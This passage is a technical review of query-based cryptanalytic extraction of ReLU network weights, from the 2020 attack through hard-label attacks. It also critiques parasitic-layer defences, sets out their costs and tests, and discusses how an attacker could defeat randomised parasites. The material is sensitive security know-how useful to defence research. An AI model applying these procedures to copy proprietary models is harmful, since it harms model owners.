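The attacker now has a set of signatures but doesn't know the order of the neurons or the scale of each signature. A functionally equivalent copy requires neither, because reordering the neurons, or rescaling them and adjusting their outgoing weights to match, doesn't change the function. For example, A's recovered expression is half the true one, so an outgoing weight of 6 instead of 3 compensates.

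The sign is also unknown, and it does matter. Reversing every sign in x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5 = 0 leaves the hyperplane unchanged but makes the neuron active on the wrong side. As *Normal Alignment* (2026) explains, a negative factor cannot move through the ReLU into the outgoing weights as a positive one can. With A's sign reversed and an outgoing weight of 6, the copy returns 1 at the input (1, 0), where the target returns 4. No other choice of outgoing weights would fix this, because the reversed neuron outputs zero wherever A should be active.

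### Recovering the signs

If a layer has no more neurons than inputs, the attacker can often test each sign directly. In the example, the attacker starts at A's critical point (0.5, 0) and uses the recovered signatures to calculate two nearby inputs, (0.6, 0.1) and (0.4, −0.1). A's value rises at one and falls at the other, while B's stays the same. The target returns 0.5 at the critical point, 1.4 at (0.6, 0.1) and 0.5 at (0.4, −0.1). The output changes only on the side where the recovered expression is positive, so its sign is correct. If the output had changed only on the other side, the attacker would reverse the signature.

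The test takes two queries per neuron and a little algebra, but it relies on the ReLU blocking negative values completely. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* shows that it fails for PReLU, an activation function that lets scaled-down negative values through. The paper recovers those networks by other means.

Most networks of practical interest have a layer that is wider than its input, so the attacker can't set each neuron's value independently. In this case, Carlini and colleagues try every combination of signs for the layer's neurons. A layer of d neurons has 2ᵈ combinations, which is about a thousand for 10 neurons, a million for 20 and a trillion for 40.

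The attacker checks a guess using critical points that all belong to one neuron in the next layer. The hidden values at these points satisfy a single linear equation if the guessed signs are right, and almost certainly do not otherwise. Guessing needs no queries, but collecting the points does. The set must include inputs on both sides of every neuron in the layer under test, so the attacker follows the next-layer neuron's hyperplane from bend to bend until it does.

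The number of queries therefore stays modest, but the computation grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues later replaced the exhaustive search with a method that runs in polynomial time.

### Peeling off the layer

Once the attacker has recovered the whole first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and attack the remaining layers as a smaller network. Chabanne and colleagues describe this as a recursive procedure over the network's depth.

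The second layer is harder to probe because the attacker can control its inputs only through the first layer and can never make them negative. The attacker steps in random directions instead of changing one hidden value at a time. They then calculate how each step changes the hidden values and solve a system of linear equations for the weights.

Errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues report that simple slope measurements leave an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer and 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. They therefore refine each layer before moving on to the next. For each neuron, the attacker calculates where its critical points should be, searches near each one for the true position, and solves for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

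The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can find its weights by solving one set of linear equations. The example has three unknowns (the outgoing weights of A and B and a final bias), and three answers from the first search are enough to solve for them. The finished copy is 6·ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which equals f everywhere.

### What the 2020 attack achieved

Carlini and colleagues judged their copies by a standard they call (ε, δ)-functional equivalence. A copy g of the target f meets it on a set of inputs if

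Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

for inputs x drawn from that set. With δ = 0, the outputs differ by no more than ε on every input in the set. For this case they calculated upper bounds on ε, which appear below as the output error. The layer sizes run from the number of inputs to the number of outputs.

| Layer sizes | Weights | Queries | Output error, at most | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
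| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2,970,000 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 65,500 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | 7.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

(The paper gives 420 parameters for the fourth network, but layers of those sizes have 620 weights.)

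The new attack is far more precise than an earlier one by Jagielski and colleagues on the 784-128-1 network, which left weight errors of up to about 0.29 and output errors of up to about 34. But the earlier attack used 1.2 million queries, fewer than half as many as the new one, so the claim in the paper's abstract of 100 times fewer queries can only refer to the deeper networks. On 10-10-10-1, an earlier method by Rolnick and Körding needed 4.2 million queries, 64 times as many as the new attack, and on 10-20-20-1 it failed in ten attempts.

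Even among these small networks, the deeper ones took more queries per weight. The two with a single hidden layer took 24 and 30, and the others took between 92 and 312. Only 10-20-20-1 has a hidden layer wider than its input, and a full sign search over 20 neurons covers only about a million combinations. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the attack would work on the wide layers of a practical network.

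The largest extraction took less than an hour. At the 2022 price used in the previous section, its queries would have cost about $2,970, compared with $10 for copying the behaviour of Sha and colleagues' image encoder.

### Where extra hyperplanes could interfere

Chabanne and colleagues aim mainly at two steps of the attack, finding critical points and filtering out those that belong to other layers. Extra hyperplanes could affect other steps as well:

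| Step | Possible effect of extra hyperplanes |
|---|---|
| Searching along a line | More corners on each line, so more splits and more queries |
| Measuring slopes | Neighbouring hyperplanes are closer, which forces shorter steps and makes rounding errors worse |
| Sorting observations | More signatures to compare and more chances of a false match |
| Recovering signs | More combinations if the new neurons widen a layer, and more bends to follow |
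| Peeling off layers | Another layer to recover for each one added, with more room for errors to build up |

A hyperplane has these effects only if the output bends there, so neurons with an outgoing weight of zero add no work for the attacker. Keeping the extra layers secret might add some protection, since the 2020 attack requires knowledge of the layer sizes. But Chabanne and colleagues note that the attack by Rolnick and Körding does not assume this knowledge.

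Chabanne and colleagues also argue that the attacker would have to filter out the artificial hyperplanes. This is true if the attacker wants to recover the original network. An attacker who wants a functionally equivalent copy of the deployed network can recover the extra layers too and keep them, which takes more work but does not require identifying which hyperplanes are artificial.

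## Parasitic layers that imitate the identity function

Extra layers can slow the attack only if they add hyperplanes that the attacker encounters. A layer that copies the outputs of a ReLU exactly adds none, because ReLU(z) = z whenever z ≥ 0, and a layer trained to copy them may add hyperplanes where the attacker would not encounter them. Chabanne and colleagues' 2020 draft used layers trained to imitate the identity alone. They later concluded that this was not enough, and in the final version, presented at a security conference in February 2021, they trained the layers to imitate the identity plus a fixed pattern of noise.

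### How a trained copy can fail to hinder the attacker

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, let a and b be the outputs of neurons A and B:

- a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Chabanne and colleagues describe two ways in which a trained layer placed after these neurons can fail to hinder the attacker, even though its weights are rarely exactly 1 and 0.

A parasitic network trained to imitate the identity function can place its corners, the points where its ReLUs switch on or off, outside the range of values it receives. For example, suppose one layer computes ReLU(a + 10) and the next subtracts 10. The added neuron would switch only at a = −10, and a never gets that low, so the output is always a. Training can easily find this solution, because a large bias keeps every value positive and the last bias shifts the values back.

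A parasitic layer can also place its corners very close to the old ones. The neuron ReLU(a − 0.01) turns on at the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.01, which is parallel to A's line. The old corner disappears because the new neuron stays at zero until a reaches 0.01. The attacker sees one corner with the correct ratio of weights and a slightly different bias, and recovers the neuron as usual.

To be useful, an added neuron has to change the direction of a boundary. For example, let ReLU(a − 0.1b) replace a. Where B is inactive, b is zero and the boundary is A's original line, 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where B is active, the boundary is 1.9x₁ + 1.1x₂ = 1. The two pieces meet at (1/3, 1/3), so A's boundary now bends there, and the attacker gets different signatures on the two sides. This makes A, a first-layer neuron, look like a neuron from a deeper layer. The replacement also changes the network's output, which falls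 from 4 to 3.7 at the input (1, 0).

A layer without biases that follows a ReLU needs some negative weights to have any effect on the attack. Its inputs are never negative, so a neuron that computes ReLU(a + 0.1b) has no negative value to cut off and adds no corner.

### How the parasitic layers are built and trained

Chabanne and colleagues build each parasite as a small convolutional network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across a larger grid of values and computes a weighted sum at each position. It needs very few weights because it uses the same ones at every position. The parasite takes some of the outputs of one layer of the target model, arranges them in a square, applies four convolutions with 5 × 5 filters, and sends the result to the next layer. The remaining outputs bypass the parasite.

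They chose convolutions because of earlier experiments by Zhang and others, who trained networks to reproduce a single image of a handwritten digit. Shallow convolutional networks learned to reproduce other images as well, but fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every value from the layer before, gave noisy images for anything except the training example. Zhang and others also found that twice as many channels as the input were enough for a convolutional network to learn the identity. A channel is one grid of values; a colour image has three. The parasite's input has one channel, so its first three convolutions have two channels each, and the last has one.

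The training data are 10,000 random grids of 16 × 16 values between 0 and 1. For each parasite, the owner draws 256 random offsets once, from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of usually 0.2. The target for each value is then

target value = input value + its fixed offset

The noise is present only in training. The finished parasite is an ordinary deterministic network, and the same query always gets the same answer.

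A parasite with biases could learn a fixed offset, but this would only shift the old boundaries. Chabanne and colleagues therefore either remove the biases from the parasite's convolutions or keep their combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) below 0.05. Without biases, the task has no exact solution, because when all the inputs are zero, every weighted sum is also zero, while the targets are the offsets. At best, the parasite adds an error that varies with the input, which is supposed to tilt the new boundaries so that they cross the old ones.

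One difficulty with this reasoning is that a convolution has only one bias per channel, so even a large bias could reproduce only the average of the 256 offsets, typically around 0.01. The filters are also the same at every position, so their output can depend on position only through effects at the edges of the grid. A network with 300 weights probably can't learn much of a random pattern this way, and the plain identity may be close to the best it can find. Chabanne and colleagues suggest that parasites without biases tend towards the noiseless identity, but they do not report how closely any of the noisy parasites reproduced their targets.

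Some of the parasites also use batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 during training, then applies a learned scale and shift. If a large bias has moved all the values to around 10, normalisation brings them back to around 0, and the next ReLU sets many of them to 0. This makes it harder to keep the values away from the parasite's corners.

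After training, batch normalisation amounts to a fixed multiplication and a fixed addition, which the owner can merge into the convolution before it. A parasite with batch normalisation and "no bias" therefore has a bias in effect. Chabanne and colleagues don't specify whether their limit of 0.05 covers the learned shift.

### The argument that the new hyperplanes are distinct

Chabanne and colleagues argue mathematically that a parasite's neurons have boundaries different from one another's and from those of the neurons before them. They consider a parasite placed directly after the target's first layer and assume that the rows of the first layer's weight table are linearly independent, meaning that no neuron's list of weights is a weighted sum of the other neurons' lists. Under this assumption, for any chosen set of first-layer values, some input produces it, so they can choose those values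 freely in their proof.

The first comparison is between a first-layer neuron i and a neuron j in the first parasitic convolution. If they had the same boundary, j's value would have to be zero whenever i's was. Suppose every first-layer value in j's 5 × 5 window is zero except one, which equals 1 and belongs to a neuron other than i. Then i's value is zero and j's value is a single filter weight plus the bias β, so that weight must equal −β. The same argument applies at every position except i's, so all the filter weights other than the one attached to i must equal −β.

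If i is in the window, that is a condition on 24 weights. Chabanne and colleagues conclude that a trained filter will not satisfy it "with high probability", but they do not specify a probability distribution. The exact identity satisfies it, with β = 0, a weight of 1 on i and the other 24 weights equal to zero, and training pushes the filter towards the identity. The filter will almost never reach it exactly, so the boundaries are mathematically distinct, but they may still lie too close together to hinder an attacker.

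The second comparison is between two neurons i and j in the same parasitic convolution, whose windows cover different positions. Suppose a first-layer value is in i's window but not in j's, and the corresponding filter weight is not zero. Increasing only that value from a critical point of j keeps j's value at zero but changes i's, so at least one of the two inputs is a critical point of j and not of i. This step is sound, given the assumptions, but it doesn't cover two neurons in different channels at the same position, because their windows are identical. Those neurons would share a boundary if their filters and biases were proportional, which is unlikely after training.

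Chabanne and colleagues can no longer choose the values freely in their proof for the later convolutions, because earlier parasitic layers have already processed them. They give the equation that would have to hold for two boundaries to coincide and say it is "very unlikely" to hold for every relevant input.

| Neurons compared | What the argument proves | What it leaves to likelihood |
|---|---|---|
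| First-layer neuron and neuron in the first parasitic convolution | Their boundaries can coincide only if all the other filter weights equal −β | The trained filter does not have this form |
| Two neurons in the first parasitic convolution with different windows | Their boundaries differ if a weight on an unshared position is not zero | That weight is not zero |
| Neurons in later parasitic convolutions | No exact result | The required equation fails for some relevant input |

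The independence assumption is strong, and it cannot hold if the first layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. According to Chabanne and colleagues, Jagielski's group considered it likely when the input is much larger than the first layer, while Carlini's group thought it true of most ReLU networks but not necessarily of the most interesting ones. The 2020 draft tested a network with 784 inputs and 512 first-layer neurons, for which the assumption could hold. The final version tested a convolutional network on the same images. The assumption fails there because 5 × 5 filters moving one pixel at a time produce at least 1,152 values from the 784 pixels with only two channels. Most of the tests also put the parasite after the second layer, where the exact part of the argument does not apply.

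A neuron's value can also be zero at an input where the network has no corner. Without a bias, a parasitic neuron is zero throughout any region where all the first-layer neurons in its window are inactive. These inputs count as critical points in the proof, but the output may be flat around them. So even if every boundary is distinct, the proof does not establish how many new corners an attacker would find or how many more queries they would need.

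### What a parasite costs to run

The parasite in the main experiments covers 256 neurons. With padding, which means adding zeros around the edge so that the grid stays 16 × 16, the cost of its four convolutions is:

| Convolution | Channels in and out | Weights | ReLU units | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 → 2 | 50 | 512 | 12,800 |
| Second | 2 → 2 | 100 | 512 | 25,600 |
| Third | 2 → 2 | 100 | 512 | 25,600 |
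| Fourth | 2 → 1 | 50 | 256 | 12,800 |
| Total | | 300 | 1,792 | 76,800 |

Each filter has 25 weights for each pair of input and output channels, and each weight is used in 256 multiplications, one per position. Biases would add seven more parameters. Four fully connected layers of 256 neurons would need 262,144 weights and the same number of multiplications.

The target model in the final experiments was LeNet, a 1990s convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. The comparison below uses the common modern form of LeNet-5, which has ReLUs, pooling (which shrinks the grids between convolutions), and connections from every channel of the first convolution to every channel of the second.

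| | One parasite | LeNet-5 | Parasite as a share of LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, without biases | 300 | 61,470 | 0.5% |
| ReLU units | 1,792 | 6,508 | 28% |
| Multiplications per image | 76,800 | 416,520 | 18% |

The ratios are approximate because the network that Chabanne and colleagues tested cannot have had exactly these sizes. In some of their tests, the parasite covered the whole first layer, which they say works only if the number of neurons is a perfect square. LeNet-5's first layer has six square channels of equal size, so its total number of neurons cannot be a perfect square.

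One parasite gives the owner a factor d of about 1.18 if computation is measured in multiplications. It adds at most 28% more boundaries. If the attacker's queries rose only in proportion to the number of ReLUs, the attacker's factor a would be about 1.28, slightly above d. A parasite helps the owner much more than that only if the attacker's effort grows faster than the number of neurons.

Covering a whole layer takes far more computation. A parasite performs 300 multiplications for each neuron it covers, so covering the 4,704 neurons in LeNet-5's first layer would take about 1.4 million, more than three times as many as the rest of the network. In a modern image classifier that performs several billion multiplications per image, the 76,800 needed to cover 256 neurons would be negligible, but those neurons would also be a tiny fraction of the network.

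Preparing the parasites takes little effort because the owner trains them separately from the target model. The owner can keep a stock of them and choose one whose noise suits a particular network. Chabanne and colleagues took the idea of adding noise from He and others, who trained the noise together with the model as a defence against adversarial examples. Chabanne's group thought retraining the target for each parasite would take too much effort.

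### The tests on handwritten digits

The 2020 draft measured only accuracy, not the effect on extraction. It used smaller parasites, with two hidden layers and no noise, in a fully connected network with hidden layers of 512, 512 and 32 neurons. On the MNIST digits, accuracy stayed at 97.9% for all eight arrangements of parasites. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy started at 51.7% and ended between 50.8% and 51.7%. These results show that a near-identity layer does little harm to accuracy.

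The final version added a measurement based on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. For the first 200 MNIST images, Chabanne and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the model's error:

altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

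They raised ε from 0.05 in steps of 0.05 until the altered image fooled the unprotected LeNet. They then added a parasite and counted how many of the altered images no longer fooled the network. The plain LeNet was 98.78% accurate, and a version with batch normalisation was 99.11% accurate.

| Target and position of the parasites | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Examples that stopped working |
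|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LeNet, one after the second convolution | 98.78% | 98.50–98.70% | 19–28% |
| Normalised LeNet, one after the second layer's normalisation and ReLU | 99.11% | 99.14–99.24% | 12–17.5% |
| Normalised LeNet, one before that normalisation and ReLU | 99.11% | 96.64–99.16% | 14–39% |
| Normalised LeNet, two or three around the second layer | 99.11% | 98.89–99.19% | 25.5–43% |
| Normalised LeNet, one covering the whole first layer | 99.11% | 93.33–99.18% | 9–52% |

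With one exception, accuracy stayed high when the parasite covered only part of the second layer. The exception was a parasite with a small bias and no normalisation of its own, placed before the target's normalisation. It reduced accuracy to 96.64%, which is 336 errors instead of 89 on MNIST's 10,000 test images, and stopped 37.5% of the examples. Parasites in this position receive negative values, although they were trained only on inputs between 0 and 1, and this may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. Two parasites in the same position that had their own normalisation left accuracy at 99.05% and 99.16%.

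The results for the whole first layer are erratic. With normalisation and a small bias, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced accuracy to 93.58%, while noise twice as large left it at 99.05%. One training run may have turned out worse than another, and the paper gives only one result for each setting. With 200 images, sampling error alone is about 4 or 5 percentage points either way for a result of 12%, and about 7 points for 43%, so many of the differences between settings may be due to chance.

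Chabanne and colleagues nonetheless prefer covering the whole layer, because it stopped more examples. They suggest that a little noise on all the neurons works better than a lot on a few. They didn't weigh this benefit against the extra computation.

### Whether changed adversarial examples can stand in for attacker cost

Chabanne and colleagues used adversarial examples to test whether the parasites had changed how the hyperplanes divide up the input space. They argue that if two models divide the space in the same way, the same adversarial examples will work on both, so a change in the examples would be evidence of new hyperplanes. New hyperplanes would mean more work for the attacker, but the researchers did not run an extraction attack on any protected network.

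The first step of this argument is wrong. Suppose the two-neuron network f assigns an input to the positive class when its output is above 2. At (0.72, 0) the output is 2.04, so an attacker who has pushed an input just over the boundary to that point has fooled the classifier. Subtracting 0.1 from the final bias lowers the output to 1.94, so the input no longer fools the classifier. But the corners don't move, and an attacker recovering the weights would need exactly as many queries as before.

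Conversely, adding a neuron that switches on only at x₁ = 5 gives the attacker another corner to find, because the 2020 attack can use any numbers as input, but the adversarial example at (0.72, 0) still works. The share of examples that stop working can therefore be high when the attacker's effort is unchanged, and zero when it has risen.

Chabanne and colleagues chose their examples in a way that makes the measurement especially sensitive to small shifts. They raised ε in steps of 0.05 and stopped at the first value that fooled the model, so an example found at 0.20 had failed at 0.15. Each example therefore lies at most 0.05 beyond the point where the predicted class changes. If those points are spread evenly over the step, moving them all 0.006 further away would stop 12% of the examples from fooling the model, and moving them 0.0215 would stop 43%. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels,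 these shifts are about 1.5 and 5.5 levels per pixel.

Any slight disturbance could do this, including one that adds no neurons. The obvious control would have been to add the same 256 offsets directly to the target's hidden values, which amounts to changing some biases in the next layer. If that had stopped a similar share of the examples, the result would have had little to do with the parasites' corners. The twelve parasites that covered the whole first layer also varied widely, stopping from 9% to 52% of the examples, although they all had the same number of ReLU units and therefore the same maximum number of new boundaries.

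Chabanne and colleagues consider whether a parasite with a small bias might only shift the boundaries. They argue that accuracy fell too little for a shift alone to explain the changed predictions on so many adversarial examples, and infer that the slopes must have changed too. But most ordinary test images lie far from the boundary between classes, while these adversarial examples lie right beside it. A shift of a few grey levels should therefore change the predictions for many of the adversarial examples and very few of the ordinary images.

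The count understates how much the outputs changed, because it omits altered images that still fool the protected network but make it predict a different wrong class. Even with those images included, the count wouldn't measure queries, operations or the error in the recovered weights.

A direct test would run the same attack with and without the parasite and compare those three quantities. In 2020 that was hard on LeNet because the attack by Carlini and colleagues had worked only on small fully connected networks, but Chabanne and colleagues could have attached a small parasite to one of those. Attacks on convolutional networks now exist, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses the case where the attacker doesn't know the architecture. Testing a protected LeNet should therefore be more practical.

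### Changing the layers between queries

Chabanne and colleagues also propose that a server could replace its parasites between queries and insert the new ones at random places. They did not test this, but it could be a much bigger obstacle to extraction than a fixed parasite.

The attack measures slopes by comparing the outputs at two nearby inputs. If different parasites process the two queries, the outputs come from two different functions. Suppose that changing the parasite moves the output by up to 0.01 either way. If the inputs are 0.0001 apart, the measured slope could be wrong by 200, which would hide the true weights. The changing layers add noise to the output, and Carlini and colleagues had already said that such noise would break their attack.

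If the server chose among ten fixed parasites, an attacker could repeat a query until it had collected all ten possible outputs, do the same for a nearby input, and pair up the outputs that are closest together. If the two inputs were close enough, the outputs in each pair would come from the same parasite. This would take roughly ten times as many queries, plus some computation for the matching.

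The factor by which queries increase grows with the number of parasites, and each parasite is small. A thousand would have 300,000 weights in total, or about 1.2 megabytes stored as 32-bit numbers. If the number of queries rose a thousandfold, the 784-32-1 network that took 602,000 queries to extract would take about 602 million, which would cost around $602,000 at the 2022 price of $1 per 1,000 queries. With an almost unlimited variety of parasites, the attacker would have to average the answers instead. Averaging reduces random error only in proportion to the square root of the number of repeats, so cutting an error of 0.01 to 0.000001 would take about 100 million repeats of each query.

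These estimates assume that the attacker receives detailed scores and needs precise slopes, and that the server changes the parasite even when a client repeats an input. The drawback is that honest customers may get slightly different scores each time they submit the same image, and a borderline image may even change class.

### Later work on parasites

Guiga, one of the inventors of the method, returned to it in a doctoral thesis, *Software protections for artificial neural networks*. For fixed parasites meant to counter mathematical attacks, the thesis again uses the change in adversarial examples to measure the change in structure. It describes the attacker as having partial access to the model.

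The thesis develops the idea of changing parasites, but against a different attacker, one who measures power consumption or electromagnetic emission. A new parasite alters the model's input on every run, so this attacker no longer knows the exact numbers being processed. Guiga tested this in two simulated attacks, and *Parasite* (2022) also reports a validation by simulation. Neither result measures how many more queries an attacker with oracle access would need.

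The effect on adversarial examples led Guiga to a separate defence against adversarial attacks. It inserts autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress and then reconstruct their input. This defence is a more natural use of the measurement, but according to the 2021 paper, parasites change only some adversarial examples and don't prevent them. An attacker could compute new ones for the protected network.

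Other researchers implicitly disagree about how to regard the original method. Zhao et al. (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, list it as a form of parameter obfuscation and repeat the claim that it complicates reverse-engineering. That same year, Kurian and Aysu presented their own training method as the first defence against cryptanalytic extraction of a network's parameters. Wu and colleagues, who broke that method in 2026, went further and called it the only defence so far that people had believed effective. Both descriptions leave out parasitic layers, which Chabanne and colleagues proposed against the same kind of attack five years before Kurian and Aysu's paper.

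## How recovery cost grows with added neurons and layers

A parasite is worth the computation it adds only if the attacker's work grows much faster than the network does. In 2020, the work required for one step of weight recovery did grow that fast. Later attacks replaced that step, and an added neuron now creates far less work for the attacker than it did when Chabanne and colleagues designed their defence.

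### Ten more neurons in 2020

The 2020 attack finds the signs of the neurons in a wide layer by trying every combination. A layer of 20 neurons takes 2²⁰ trials, or about a million, and adding ten neurons to it multiplies that number by 1,024.

For comparison, if the work grew with the cube of the layer's width, the same ten neurons would multiply it by (30/20)³, or about 3.4. The cubic rate is only an illustration, although solving d linear equations in d unknowns by the standard method takes on the order of d³ operations.

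| Hidden layers | Exhaustive search (trials) | Cubic illustration (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 20 neurons | 1,048,576 | 8,000 |
| One layer of 30 neurons | 1,073,741,824 | 27,000 |
| A layer of 20 and a layer of 10 | 1,049,600 | 9,000 |

Under exhaustive search, the number of extra trials depends heavily on where the owner puts the ten neurons. The attacker settles the signs of one layer before starting on the next, so a new layer adds its own combinations to the total instead of multiplying it. Ten neurons in a layer of their own add only 1,024 trials to the original million. So even in 2020, an owner who wanted to make this step harder for the attacker had to make the layers wide.

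### Recovering signs without trying every combination

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential step with two methods. In one, the attacker solves a system of linear equations. The attacker takes a small step from some input, uses the recovered signatures to calculate how much each neuron's value changes, and measures how much the output changes. The change in output is a weighted sum of the neurons' changes, so after enough steps in different directions the attacker can solve for the weights. A weight of zero means the neuron is inactive at that input, which reveals its sign. A layer of d neurons needs d independent directions, and usually only the first layer has that many.

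The other method, the neuron wiggle, adapts the two-sided test for narrow layers. The attacker starts at one of the neuron's critical points and steps both ways along the direction that changes this neuron the most. The attacker then assumes the neuron is active on the side where the output changes more.

Many other neurons in a wide layer also respond to the step, but they don't drown out the target neuron's signal. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) explains that in a layer of width d, each of the other neurons changes by only about 1/√d as much as the target neuron. The combined size of their changes (the square root of the sum of squares) is therefore about equal to the target neuron's change at any width, and including the target neuron raises the total by a factor of about √2, or 1.4.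 In the paper's experiments, the factor was closer to 1.2.

A single test can be wrong, so the attacker repeats it at many critical points and takes a majority vote. If each vote is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 votes give 99% confidence, while at 65% about 100 are enough. At 1,000 votes per neuron, a layer of 256 neurons needs 256,000 tests, compared with 2²⁵⁶ trials for the exhaustive search.

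Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, tested how reliably the wiggle recovers signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had used it to find all but ten signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, starting from correct signatures. On a much smaller network, with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, Liu and colleagues found that it got every sign right in only two of the seven layers they tested. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* had recommended an exhaustive search over the signs of the uncertain neurons, which again requires exponential effort.

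Liu and colleagues instead combined the two methods. They used the wiggle for the neurons with the clearest votes, removed those neurons from the system of equations, and solved for the rest. This recovered every sign correctly in both networks, again with correct earlier layers supplied. On the larger network, the wiggle alone made 15 mistakes with the same budget of critical points.

### What extra depth costs

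Once sign recovery was solved, signature recovery became the bottleneck. *Beyond Slow Signs* attacked a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each and stopped after 36 hours, having recovered only six neurons in the fourth layer. Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two effects of depth.

An attacker can reach a deep layer only through the layers before it. If three neurons in the second layer are active at some input, at most three independent changes can pass through to later layers. An attacker who wants a neuron's weights on four active third-layer neurons then has four unknowns but at most three useful equations. In the fourth layer of the eight-neuron-wide network, only about 6% of the critical points gave a solvable system. Liu and colleagues could use at least 90% of the points by combining the incomplete solutions from pairs of them.

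An attacker can also mistake critical points from deeper layers for points of the layer under attack. This can happen when two critical points of the same deeper neuron share the same pattern of active neurons in the layers in between. Such coincidences are rarer in wider networks. When Liu and colleagues attacked the fourth layer of a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons, only 3 of the 189 candidate neurons came from another layer. Widening every layer therefore makes this step easier for the attacker, although the wider layers take more computation to process.

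With these repairs, Liu and colleagues ran the whole attack from queries alone, on a desktop processor and with raw 64-bit outputs. The totals below include the queries and times for both signatures and signs.

| Inputs, hidden layers, outputs | Weights | Queries | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, eight of 8 neurons, 1 | 6,728 | 297 million | 1 h 47 min | 74.8% coverage |
| 3,072, eight of 8 neurons, 10 | 25,104 | 933 million | 19 h 31 min | 73.5% coverage |
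| 784, eight of 16 neurons, 1 | 14,352 | 592 million | over 8 h | Stopped at the seventh layer |

Coverage is the share of random inputs whose output depends only on weights the attacker recovered. On about three quarters of inputs, the copies' relative error was at most 0.00003 for the first network and 0.0004 for the second. On the rest, the error could be much larger.

These networks are tiny but expensive to copy. Extracting the first took about 44,000 queries per weight, while the 2020 attack needed 24 per weight for the network with 32 hidden neurons. At the 2022 price of $1 per 1,000 queries, the extraction would have cost $297,000. That is a hundred times as much as the largest extraction in 2020, which recovered fifteen times as many weights but from a network with a single hidden layer.

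Even so, the total cost of recovering a deeper network is closer to the sum of its layers' costs than to their product. In the first network, recovering the signatures of each layer after the first took between 19 and 33 million queries, with no sharp rise in the last layers. The counts are similar partly because Liu and colleagues allotted the same 3,000 critical points to each of these layers. The quality of recovery fell with depth. In the 16-neuron-wide network, coverage was complete for the first three layers, 88% for the sixth and 28% for the seventh, where only 12 of the 16 signatures were recovered, at low precision.

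When the experimenters supplied exact values for all earlier layers, the same method recovered at least 93% of the weights that affect the output in every layer of that network. The seventh layer is therefore not especially hard to recover in itself, but the attacker must work with errors carried over from the six earlier layers. Liu and colleagues name rounding error as the main limit on the full attack.

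### When the service returns only a label

With hard labels, the attacker cannot see slopes at all and can only find the decision boundary, where the answer changes from one class to another. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that this is enough to recover the weights, at a cost that grows extremely fast. For d₀ inputs, n neurons, k hidden layers and a search precision of ε, they give

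- queries: on the order of d₀ × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε)
- computation: on the order of n × 2^(n² + n + k)

The attack needs n + 1 boundary points at which particular sets of neurons are active. Since n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, the attacker collects a number of points proportional to 2ⁿ, then tries combinations of n + 1 of them until one gives a consistent network.

Each added neuron doubles the number of queries the attack needs, so ten added neurons multiply it by 1,024. The computation grows faster than the queries. With one hidden layer, going from four neurons to five multiplies it by 1,280. The networks in the experiments had at most four neurons, although some had 100,000 parameters because each neuron had tens of thousands of inputs. If this had remained the best hard-label attack, a few extra neurons would have been a powerful defence.

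It was overtaken within weeks. The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues, presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, runs in polynomial time. (They describe the queries of the earlier attack as polynomial too, which the formula above contradicts.)

The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker follows the boundary until it bends and measures the orientation of the two pieces. In three dimensions, the pieces meet in a line, like the two sides of a roof, and this line lies in the neuron's critical hyperplane. Two such lines from the same neuron determine the plane. To find the neuron's sign, the attacker measures how far the boundary continues on each side of the bend before a neuron in a later layer bends it again. This distance tends to be shorter on the side where the first neuron is active.

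Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with GPU support, and recovering the signs took about 8.5 hours. These times understate the effort of a real attack because the researchers calculated slopes from the target's weights instead of measuring them through queries, assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered exactly, and left out the time needed to group the bends by neuron.

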